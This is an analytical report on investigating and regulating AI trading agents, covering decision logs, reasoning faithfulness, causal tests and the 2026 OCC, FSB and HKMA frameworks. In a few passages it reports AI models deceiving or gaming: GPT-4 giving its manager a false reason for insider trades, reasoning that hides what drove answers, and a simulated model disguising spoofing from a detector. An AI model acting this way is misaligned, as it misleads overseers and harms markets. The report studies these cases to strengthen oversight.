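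Khatchadourian compared repeated runs of agents on two simulated back-office jobs, checking compliance alerts and fixing data problems. On the data job, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, a trade had been recorded with a negative price. The agent quarantined it in every run, but called the tool for escalating the problem to a person only in the first. Comparing only the decisions would not have shown this difference. In three compliance cases, another model called the same tools in the same order across runs but reached different decisions.

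The models in this study are fairly old, and none of them traded. The problems with its logs are probably more relevant to a trading firm. For one vendor's models, the logs recorded a randomness setting of zero, although the software had never sent that setting. If the software couldn't find a decision in the agent's output, it filled in a default decision without marking it as a default. When decisions varied between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tool results empty, losing information about the cases most worth investigating. A firm could easily make similar mistakes and not find out until it needed the records.

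### What the agent's own reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not tell an investigator why a model made a trade, even if it's clear and sensible. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the output. According to Davies and Bearman, a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, or the text may help the model calculate its answer without describing that calculation. They argue that no single test detects every kind of unfaithful reasoning.

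One common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. In earlier work that Young cites, the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

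A firm that stores only the short explanation attached to each order could lose most of the evidence. In a simpler keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Other researchers are more positive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do in a similar case. They measured

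gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, a gain of 25% (0.05 ÷ 0.20). Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones.

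But some explanations were badly misleading. Mayne and colleagues used five AI models as observers, and the explanation led all five to the wrong prediction in about 7% of cases for leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

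The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can leave out one cause and still be useful for prediction. Neither involved trading, and both used simple questions with a fixed set of answers. The agent's statement that the holding was above target is a sensible place to start investigating the $5 million sale, but the agent might have written the same thing if the news story had prompted the sale. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record, because models can do longer and longer tasks without writing down their reasoning, according to *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026).

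### Proving intent and assigning blame

The US ban on spoofing depends on what the trader intended. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person criminally convicted under it, and prosecutors could prove what he wanted from his software. The programmer who wrote it testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work as a decoy. The trading records supported this, since one exchange filled more than a third of his small orders but fewer than one in a thousand of his large ones.

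If a manager tells an agent only to trade cheaply and it starts spoofing, investigators may find no request to spoof. The trading records would still show the pattern of cancellations, and the agent's instructions could show whether anyone had asked for it. The agent's written reasoning is harder to use as evidence. A plan in it to mislead other traders would be damaging, but the absence of one wouldn't clear the firm. In the 2023 insider-trading experiment, GPT-4 gave its manager a false reason for its trades.

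EU law depends less on intent, though intent still matters for criminal charges. The Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal, even if the trader didn't mean to mislead. The trader has a defence if the order had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. A firm that can't show why its agent sent the order will struggle to use that defence.

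Insider trading cases may not require investigators to trace a trade back to its reasons. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a trade generally counts as based on inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. If an agent's log includes a confidential merger tip from before it bought the shares, that record may be enough, without proof that the tip caused the purchase. A court might still have to decide whether a firm is aware of something that only its agent has read.

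RTS 22 states in its introduction that algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". But regulators can't fine an algorithm, so its identification code is a way to find the firm and people behind it. CMS notes that a firm remains fully and solely responsible for complying with EU trading rules even when it uses third-party algorithms.

Inside the firm, responsibility is less clear. The 13:05 sale involved a slow database, software that lost its memory in a crash, a model that used the figure without checking it, and perhaps a trader who approved the order. Without the full record, the trader's approval may be the only step tied to a named person, and she could take the blame for data that her screen didn't show.

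The firm may also fix the wrong thing. If it concludes that the model misread the position, it might buy a better model and leave the database unchanged. The new model would receive the same $24 million figure after the next crash.

### Better records and better tests

Signed logs can show whether anyone has altered a record. The software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of each entry, and includes it in the next entry before adding a digital signature. If someone changes an old entry, it will no longer match the hash stored in the next one, unless they can also rewrite and re-sign the rest of the log. The firm should therefore keep the signing key, and regular copies of the latest hash, away from the team that runs the agent.

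Signatures don't make a log complete or accurate. They would have protected Khatchadourian's incorrect randomness setting just as well as a correct one. A document can't be recovered from its hash, so the firm has to store the document too.

Storing the logs is cheap. If a rebalancing takes 50 steps and the software saves 200 kilobytes at each one, the log is 10 megabytes. Ten portfolios rebalanced every trading day would produce about 25 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Keeping the logs secure and private costs more, because they would contain client positions and trading plans. Someone has to control access to them for years and decide what to delete when the retention period ends.

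Version pinning means running one fixed release of a model until the firm chooses to change it. This makes replays more reliable and gives validators a stable system to test. But the firm misses later improvements, including security fixes, and a vendor's promise not to change a version is hard to check from outside. With an open-weight model, the firm can archive the parameters and run them years later, though it may have to keep the old hardware and software to get identical output.

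Causal tests come closest to showing why the agent sold. The investigator changes something the agent saw, reruns the agent many times, and compares the results. For the $5 million sale, she could vary the position and the news story together and might get results like these hypothetical ones.

| Position shown | News story | Runs in which the agent sold |
|---|---|---|
| $24 million | Included | 49 of 50 |
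| $24 million | Removed | 48 of 50 |
| $16 million | Included | 4 of 50 |
| $16 million | Removed | 0 of 50 |

The position made nearly all the difference. Changing both inputs together matters because either one alone might have been enough to cause the sale. In that case, the agent would still sell if the investigator removed only the story or corrected only the position, and she might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

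Investigators can also change the agent's reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from that point. If the agent still sells after the step is changed to "the holding is on target", the original statement probably didn't cause the sale. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether individual steps are necessary and sufficient for the answer, and needs only the access that a vendor's customers have.

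These tests provide evidence that reading the text can't. *RFEval* (2026) separates consistent reasoning from reasoning that influences the answer, and a model can produce consistent reasoning that has no influence. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a study of trading agents, a language model labelled whether each explanation mentioned the agent's positions, past prices or news. These labels show what the agents wrote about, but a factor can appear in every explanation without affecting the trades.

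The four-way test above takes 200 runs, so at an assumed 50 cents a run it would cost $100 per order. That is a small expense after a serious incident, but testing all 400 of a trader's daily orders would cost $40,000 a day. The firm could instead test a small random sample, plus any order that lost a lot of money. The results would describe what the agent tends to do in that situation, not what happened inside the model at 13:05, and they would be unreliable if the vendor had changed the model since.

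### Are human traders any easier to explain?

People, like AI agents, don't always know their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Financial firms and courts have always had to deal with traders who misremember, rationalise or lie. It would be unfair to demand a perfect account of an agent's reasons when nobody can get one from a person.

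Firms can question a trader about a sale, compare her answers with her messages and her colleagues' memories, and discipline her if she lied. She will usually remember a sale she made two hours earlier. An agent can also answer questions, but after a restart its only information about that sale will be the records the firm gives it, and the reason it gives may be plausible but made up.

An agent is easier to investigate than a human trader in one respect. If a firm saved the agent's inputs and can still run the same version, it can roughly recreate the original decision and rerun it many times with different inputs, which is impossible with a person. The investigation may also be more useful, because a fault in one agent can affect every portfolio it manages.

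## What the new frameworks for agents require

Supervisors spent much of 2026 writing guidance on AI agents, which partly fills the gap left when US agencies excluded them from SR 26-2 in April. The FSB published its final international practices in October, and the OCC followed in November with a framework for its examiners. Neither document is binding, but together they give a bank a fair idea of what a supervisor might ask about a trading agent.

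### What OCC examiners look at

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced the examiner framework on 4 November 2026. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general, including ordinary systems. The framework covers banks' market activities as well as lending, payments and customer service. The OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems.

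The main principle is that controls could get stricter as the possible harm from an agent increases, however advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Knight Capital's 2012 losses support this view, since they came from old code that did little more than send orders.

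The OCC sorts sixteen components, or areas to examine, into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the table are examples.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the rebalancing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it trade futures, and for what? |
| Risk | Risk classification | How much could it lose before someone stops it? |
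| Control | Human oversight, model risk, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What happens if the position database is out of date? |
| Oversight | Accountability, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Who owns the agent, and who watches it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Who finishes a rebalancing after a shutdown? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | When did the bank last test the kill switch? |

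Model risk management is on this list, so OCC examiners may apply some of its ideas to agents even though SR 26-2 doesn't cover them. The OCC accepts that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that give varying outputs, change often or run on another company's model, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. It encourages banks to test whether a system produces false output, can be deliberately misled or behaves differently when given similar prompts.

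Validators could test the last of these by giving the rebalancing agent two instructions that mean the same thing, such as "finish by the close" and "complete before the market shuts", and running each 50 times. If the agent sells the whole excess holding in 48 runs with the first wording but only 31 with the second, its behaviour depends on a difference in phrasing that the firm probably didn't think mattered. The validators would have to decide how many runs to do and how much variation to accept, because the OCC prescribes neither.

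The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and the agency doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. It applies to national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. State bank supervisors published a separate framework for their own examiners in September.

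Banks still have good reason to read it. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to it when they evaluate a bank's AI. SR 11-7 was also only guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The American Banker piece mentions this finding and argues that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectations whatever its label. The Act defines rules broadly, so the finding doesn't make guidance enforceable, but it helps explain why banks are wary of documents that officially require nothing.

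By October, before the framework came out, US examiners were asking banks how they limit agents, audit their decisions and shut them down. The asset manager in the rebalancing example could show examiners its order limits and demonstrate its kill switch. The audit question is harder to answer, because the log would have to show that the position data behind the 13:05 sale was out of date.

### Which tier the rebalancing agent belongs in

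The OCC also gives examiners four illustrative risk tiers, with Tier 1 the most critical. Steptoe lists seven factors for choosing a tier: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Provenance here means where the system came from, such as an outside vendor, not the record behind a particular order.

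If the asset manager's parent is a national bank and the agent can trade without approval, the agent belongs in Tier 1, which Jones Day describes as covering systems that have significant autonomy and a possible customer or financial impact. If the agent only drafts a list of trades for a trader to enter, the risk is much lower. But because it still has to read the portfolio's holdings, it may not qualify for Tier 4, which is for human-controlled systems that expose no customer or financial data.

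An agent that needs approval for each order would probably fall in between, and the right tier depends on how well the approver reviews the orders. The OCC warns that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). If one trader approves 400 orders a day, with 72 seconds for each, an examiner could reasonably treat the agent as if it traded alone.

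Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for Tier 1 or any other tier, although riskier uses may warrant less autonomy, better human oversight and more rigorous testing. For the rebalancing agent, the bank could reasonably start by giving each job its own selling budget and removing any tool the agent doesn't need.

Greenberg Traurig also advises banks to plan for systems that operate incorrectly as well as for outages. At 13:05 the database, the agent and the order system were all running, so a monitor that only checked for outages would have shown nothing wrong. A better drill would feed the agent a false position in a test environment, then measure how long staff take to stop it and check whether they can work out which trades it has completed.

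An agent's risk tier can change even if its underlying model stays the same. Steptoe points out that new permissions may materially alter an agent's risk. Suppose a bank approved a rebalancing agent that could only buy and sell shares. If a manager later gives it a tool for trading futures, the agent can take on exposure that the original assessment didn't cover. The bank therefore needs to review the tier whenever it changes the agent's tools or limits.

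A weakness of this approach is that the tiers apply to one use at a time, and the OCC explicitly avoids suggesting that banks must add up their AI risk. A bank could have twenty agents, each of modest risk, that all run on the same language model and make the same mistake on the same day. Greenberg Traurig suggests that banks assess their exposure across shared providers, which would help, but the tiers don't require it.

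### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB wrote its guidance for all financial institutions, so it is relevant to hedge funds and brokers as well as banks. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, contains twelve practices in two groups, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), also contains twelve practices and describes them in more detail.

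The first four cover how the firm is run. The board sets the direction, named people take responsibility, the firm includes AI in its risk management and documents its use, and staff keep their skills up to date. The other eight cover the life of an AI system. A firm should assess how important and risky each use is, select a suitable model, govern the data, consider how explainable the system is, test its performance and arrange human oversight. It should also manage cyber risk and outside suppliers.

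Choosing a suitable model may matter more than it seems. Conventional software can calculate how far each holding is from its target, and a fixed algorithm can split up the orders. The language model is mainly useful for reading news and deciding when to depart from the usual plan. The manager could therefore leave the rebalancing to conventional software and have the agent flag news for the trader. This would give up some flexibility, but a false news item could no longer set off a chain of sales.

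The draft described six models of human oversight, according to The Asian Banker. For agents, the FSB pointed to "human-in-command", in which people set the boundaries and oversee the system without approving individual decisions. It reasoned that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them.

The final version puts more weight on human approval. CNA reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the level of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

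The new wording changes less than it seems to, because the draft already included approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a threshold, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The draft also suggested approval by two people for some transactions, restrictions on access to payment systems, and audit trails, as TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports. The new wording helps mainly by encouraging firms to consider triggers for approval other than transaction size.

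In the stale-position example, the agent had already sold its $8 million excess when it sold another $8 million at 13:05. It then bought futures at 15:30 to cover the gap. Here is what some possible triggers would have done.

| The agent must ask a person if | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| An order is above $5 million | None, because the agent split the sale |
| Its sales of a stock exceed the amount planned that morning | Stops the 13:05 sale |
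| The position database disagrees with the broker's records | Stops the 13:05 sale |
| It wants to use futures in a rebalancing | Misses the sale but stops the hedge |

Ordinary software has to check these conditions. If requests for help depend on the language model, none will be sent at 13:05, because nothing in the model's input suggests a problem.

Good triggers would also give the trader fewer orders to review, but the firm should check a sample of the orders that weren't flagged to find out what the triggers miss.

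### Are agents like employees?

In its draft, the FSB suggested that firms could adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this idea and tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison did have some practical value because, as TechInformed notes, it drew attention to identity, access rights and responsibility. When a trader joins a firm, she gets her own login, a trading limit and a manager, and she loses her access when she leaves. The same should apply to an agent. If it uses a trader's login instead, the records will show that she placed its orders, and the firm may forget to cancel its access when the project ends.

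But comparing agents to human traders can also make firms too trusting. A human trader told to sell a portfolio at low cost would normally understand that she still has to sell the difficult holdings, whereas an agent might leave them unsold. A trader who has done well for two years will probably still be competent next month, but an agent's record is weaker evidence because its actions and capabilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts, as the FSB warns in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

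Firms also rely on incentives that don't work on an agent. A trader may follow the rules partly because she could lose her job or go to prison. Fifty copies of an agent could also easily misread a news story in the same way at the same time, which fifty human traders are unlikely to do.

The FSB was probably right to drop the label. Firms can still give every agent its own identity, limited access and a responsible manager without assuming it will have a new employee's common sense.

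### Hong Kong, Singapore and the UK

Hong Kong has gone further than most places in asking what rules should govern agents. In October, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, replaced its 2019 AI principles with nine new ones, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. The HKMA then published a discussion paper on agents on 2 November. The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026) reports that the HKMA is asking how banks should assign responsibility for an agent, and whether the industry needs a central register of trusted agents or a "know your agent" standard similar to the identity checks on customers.

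A register could show supervisors who owns each agent and, if it listed the underlying models, how many banks depend on the same one. It would be much less useful for explaining a trade. An entry could also go out of date whenever a bank changed an agent's instructions, so the HKMA would have to decide which changes to record.

The HKMA also planned to explore "intent-anchored accountability", which presumably means judging an agent's actions against what the people responsible for it intended. This would require a firm to write down its intentions before the agent starts. An instruction such as "Rebalance cheaply" would be too vague, because an agent that leaves the difficult holdings unsold could seem to have followed it.

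Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the banking industry has welcomed the paper, but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response to the paper, proposes a test of whether customers can challenge an agent's decision. To challenge the 13:05 sale, an investment client would need the manager to have kept a proper record of it.

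An asset manager in Hong Kong would probably watch the Securities and Futures Commission more closely, because it regulates securities firms. According to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026), its chief executive, Julia Leung, considers it unrealistic for people to review every intermediate step an agent takes, and she plans principles-based guidance for more autonomous systems. In the commission's survey of 20 large financial firms, 30% already used agents in their business and another 25% were piloting them.

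Singapore's approach is likely to stay close to the FSB's. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), led the FSB's work on AI (FSB, 2026). In November 2025, MAS consulted on AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, including their use of agents, so its proposals would apply to asset managers that don't belong to a bank.

Another Singapore agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gave the FSB more technical advice. IMDA suggested letting agents connect only to approved servers and logging all their interactions with other systems. It also recommended "taint tracing", following untrusted data through a system. In the rebalancing example, the software could label a news story as untrusted and require approval for any order that depends on it. But once a language model has read the story, the story could influence everything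 the model writes afterwards. The firm might have to treat every later order as tainted, or let a separate model read the news and pass on only a few checked facts.

The UK's FCA is planning a framework for agents in finance that will cover their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also wants firms to include significant AI failures and near misses in their incident reports. If a control had blocked the 13:05 sale, the attempt might have counted as a near miss. With enough of these reports, regulators would learn how often such chains begin, which nobody currently knows.

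### Using software to supervise agents

Most of this guidance leaves firms responsible for watching their own agents. *The Agentic Regulator* proposes four layers of monitoring software, one of which regulators would run themselves. Each layer could use anything from fixed rules to AI agents. The paper uses spoofing to illustrate how the layers would work.

| Layer | Who runs it | Role in the spoofing case | Evidence |
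|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The firm, beside each agent | Detects spoofing by one agent and discourages it | Simulations of two methods |
| Firm-level governance | The firm | Combines orders from all its agents | Argument only |
| External regulation | Regulators | Looks for patterns across firms and alerts investigators | Argument only |
| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Provides independent checks on the controls | Argument only |

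Suppose one of the asset manager's agents places large buy orders in a stock and cancels them a few seconds later. The orders make demand look stronger, and the price rises slightly. A second agent then sells. The software monitoring the first agent records cancelled orders but no profit, and the software monitoring the second records an ordinary sale. Only the firm-level layer has the information to connect the cancelled orders to the sale. If the two agents belong to different firms, the regulator's layer would have to find the pattern.

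The evidence for the first layer comes from two earlier simulations. In the experiment by Byrd, a co-author of the paper, penalties reduced a learning agent's tendency to spoof. In the other, a model learned to disguise its spoofing. When the researchers set a second model to detect the spoofing, the first eventually became an honest market maker, a trader who offers to both buy and sell.

Both methods change how an agent learns, so they are hard to apply to an agent that runs on a rented language model, which the firm usually can't retrain. The firm could still use the detector to block suspicious orders, but this would only screen for known kinds of spoofing and wouldn't ensure that the agent was honest.

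Nobody has tested the four layers together. According to the paper's summary, the case study shows how the controls stop harmful behaviour in real time, but the case study only explains where the earlier methods might fit. It gives no figures for how quickly the firm-level or regulatory software would act or how many mistakes it would make.

False alarms could be a serious problem. If the firm-level software checks 100,000 sequences of legitimate orders a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 100 false alarms. If it also catches one real case of spoofing that day, only about 1% of the alarms are genuine. Stopping an agent after every alarm would disrupt normal trading, and asking people to review every alarm would soon cause the fatigue that already weakens human approval.

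The regulator's layer would let regulators send compulsory updates to the controls at every firm. This would help them respond quickly to a new kind of manipulation, but a faulty update could block legitimate trading across the market. The paper recommends both standard components and a diverse mix of them, and argues that standardisation doesn't require every component to be alike. That may be true of their internal design, but a compulsory rule would still apply to every firm.

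Regulators would also need detailed data from firms, but the SEC is reducing the amount it keeps. The paper proposes privacy techniques that let regulators study combined data without seeing each firm's secrets. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern would still need a way to identify the firms behind it.

### The frameworks against the four failures

The table compares what each framework would have a firm or supervisor do. The HKMA column covers the regulator's proposals for agents, including topics it had announced for the discussion paper, and draws on its October guidance for human oversight.

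| | OCC framework | FSB practices | HKMA proposals | *The Agentic Regulator* | Could a firm test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misalignment | Define the purpose and permitted uses | Expect agents to misread goals; test and monitor them | Tie accountability to intent | Detect known misconduct | Partly, if the purpose is specific |
| Unintended action chain | Restrict permissions and orders; be able to stop the agent | Set boundaries and approval triggers | Create ways to intervene | Monitor all agents and slow or stop them | Yes, by simulating a chain |
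| Over-reliance | Give reviewers the time, information and authority to refuse | Match oversight to risk and autonomy | Ensure effective human oversight | Require approval in riskier conditions | Yes, by seeding errors |
| Lack of decision provenance | Keep documents that allow an audit | Document AI use; keep audit trails | Consider a register of agents | Log every intervention | Partly, by trying to reconstruct a trade |
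| Is it binding? | No | No | No, under discussion | No, academic proposal | |

The frameworks are strongest on action chains, partly because they borrow from trading controls that already work. A firm can simulate forty sales of $4.9 million and see where its controls stop them. The OCC and FSB guidance also recognises that a human reviewer may not be effective. But none of the frameworks sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a firm could satisfy the wording with a well-qualified reviewer who catches only 30% of the agent's errors.

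The new frameworks are weaker on decision provenance. Devin, who responded to the FSB's draft as an individual, argued that existing rules and initiatives don't specify the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision made with AI. The audit trails in the draft would record an agent's transactions, but a record of the 13:05 sale doesn't show that the agent had used an old position. The log in *The Agentic Regulator* has a similar gap. It records the software's interventions, so it might contain nothing about the sale if no control reacted to it.

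Goal misalignment is still the hardest failure to address. Greenberg Traurig recommends that banks describe an agent's purpose in terms they can test. The asset manager could replace "rebalance the portfolio cheaply" with "bring every holding to within 0.25 percentage points of its target by the close, and report any exceptions". An agent that skipped the hard-to-sell stocks would then clearly fail the test. An agent could still pass by accepting terrible prices in the last five minutes, so the description also needs a limit on cost.

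Most of the binding rules for trading agents were written for other technology. RTS 6 and the Market Access Rule already require firms to limit orders, whether or not they follow the newer guidance.

### Extending old categories or writing new rules

Both the OCC and the FSB want firms to manage agents through their existing risk functions. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and the FSB expects firms to fit its practices into the frameworks they already have. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* argues that firms with mature risk programmes can often extend them to AI. JPMorganChase told the FSB that it strongly agreed with practices that focus on outcomes and are proportionate to how an AI system is used, although a large bank has an interest in flexible guidance.

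This approach has two advantages. A bank already has people responsible for vendors, cybersecurity and trading limits, and a new department might duplicate their work or leave them unsure who is in charge. A separate regime would also need a legal definition of an agent. Firms disagree about what counts as one, and a firm could try to avoid the rules by describing its agent as an ordinary program. Judging a system by the harm it can do mostly avoids the need for a definition.

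A chain can pass through several departments without any of them seeing a serious fault. In the rebalancing example, the technology team owned the slow database, the model risk team reviewed the agent, the trading desk approved the orders, and the risk team's limits allowed them. Ramasamy, another individual respondent to the FSB, argued that the main risk in systems of several agents lies in the hand-offs between them, and that model risk management has no natural place for it. The hand-off between the position database and the agent caused a similar problem even with one agent.

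A firm could fix much of this without a new category by making one person responsible for the whole process, from the data the agent receives to the final position. That person would need the authority to make other teams fix their parts. The firm could then require a test of the whole process before launch and after each material change.

RTS 6 offers some support for more specific rules. In it, EU regulators set separate requirements for algorithmic trading, some of them precise enough to test, such as the annual stress test at twice the highest recent trading volume. They could add similar rules for agents, perhaps requiring firms to preserve every input behind an order and to test the agent with a false position. These would be easier to enforce than a general expectation of good governance.

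Rules this specific can also become outdated. A requirement to store a model's written reasoning, for example, would be less useful if later models wrote less of it down. Regulators could reduce this risk by specifying what a firm must be able to demonstrate and letting the firm choose the method. For instance, they might require a firm to reconstruct a randomly chosen trade within two days, but not prescribe the logging software.

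### What it costs to delay a useful agent

Being too cautious also has drawbacks. According to PYMNTS, the FSB warns that firms that don't adopt AI may become less competitive and less able to detect and manage cyber threats. Its draft made a similar point about financial fraud. The American Banker piece argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models had been slowing thoughtful deployment.

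The HKMA's tests give some idea of what firms could lose by waiting. In a supervised programme, 20 banks and 14 technology companies tried 27 uses of AI, more than 60% of which involved agents. The Standard reports that one risk-analysis agent cut query times by 95% with full accuracy, and that a fraud detection system cut the time taken to accept new customers by about 40%. But neither system placed trades, and a perfect score in a trial may be weak evidence about rare failures.

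Whether delaying a trading agent costs or saves a firm money depends on the controls the firm could put in place now. Suppose the rebalancing agent saves 10 basis points on $20 million of trades, or $20,000 per rebalancing. With a $20 million daily limit, the expected harm calculated earlier with Nagaraj and Lee's formula was about $11,700. The firm would gain about $8,300 per rebalancing, so delaying a monthly rebalancing agent by six months would cost it about $50,000. Without the limit, the expected harm was about $115,000, so each month of delay would save the firm about $95,000.

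These figures depend on guesses about how often the agent fails and how much it loses, and they leave out harm to other investors. The saving is also uncertain until the agent has traded. A firm could start with much smaller orders and have a person approve the full list of trades, then raise the limits as it gathers evidence. A smaller firm may find even this too expensive, because a firm managing $40 million has to build the same tests and records as one managing $40 billion. The smaller firm might do better to keep using a conventional rebalancing program until a vendor can supply an agent with those controls built in.
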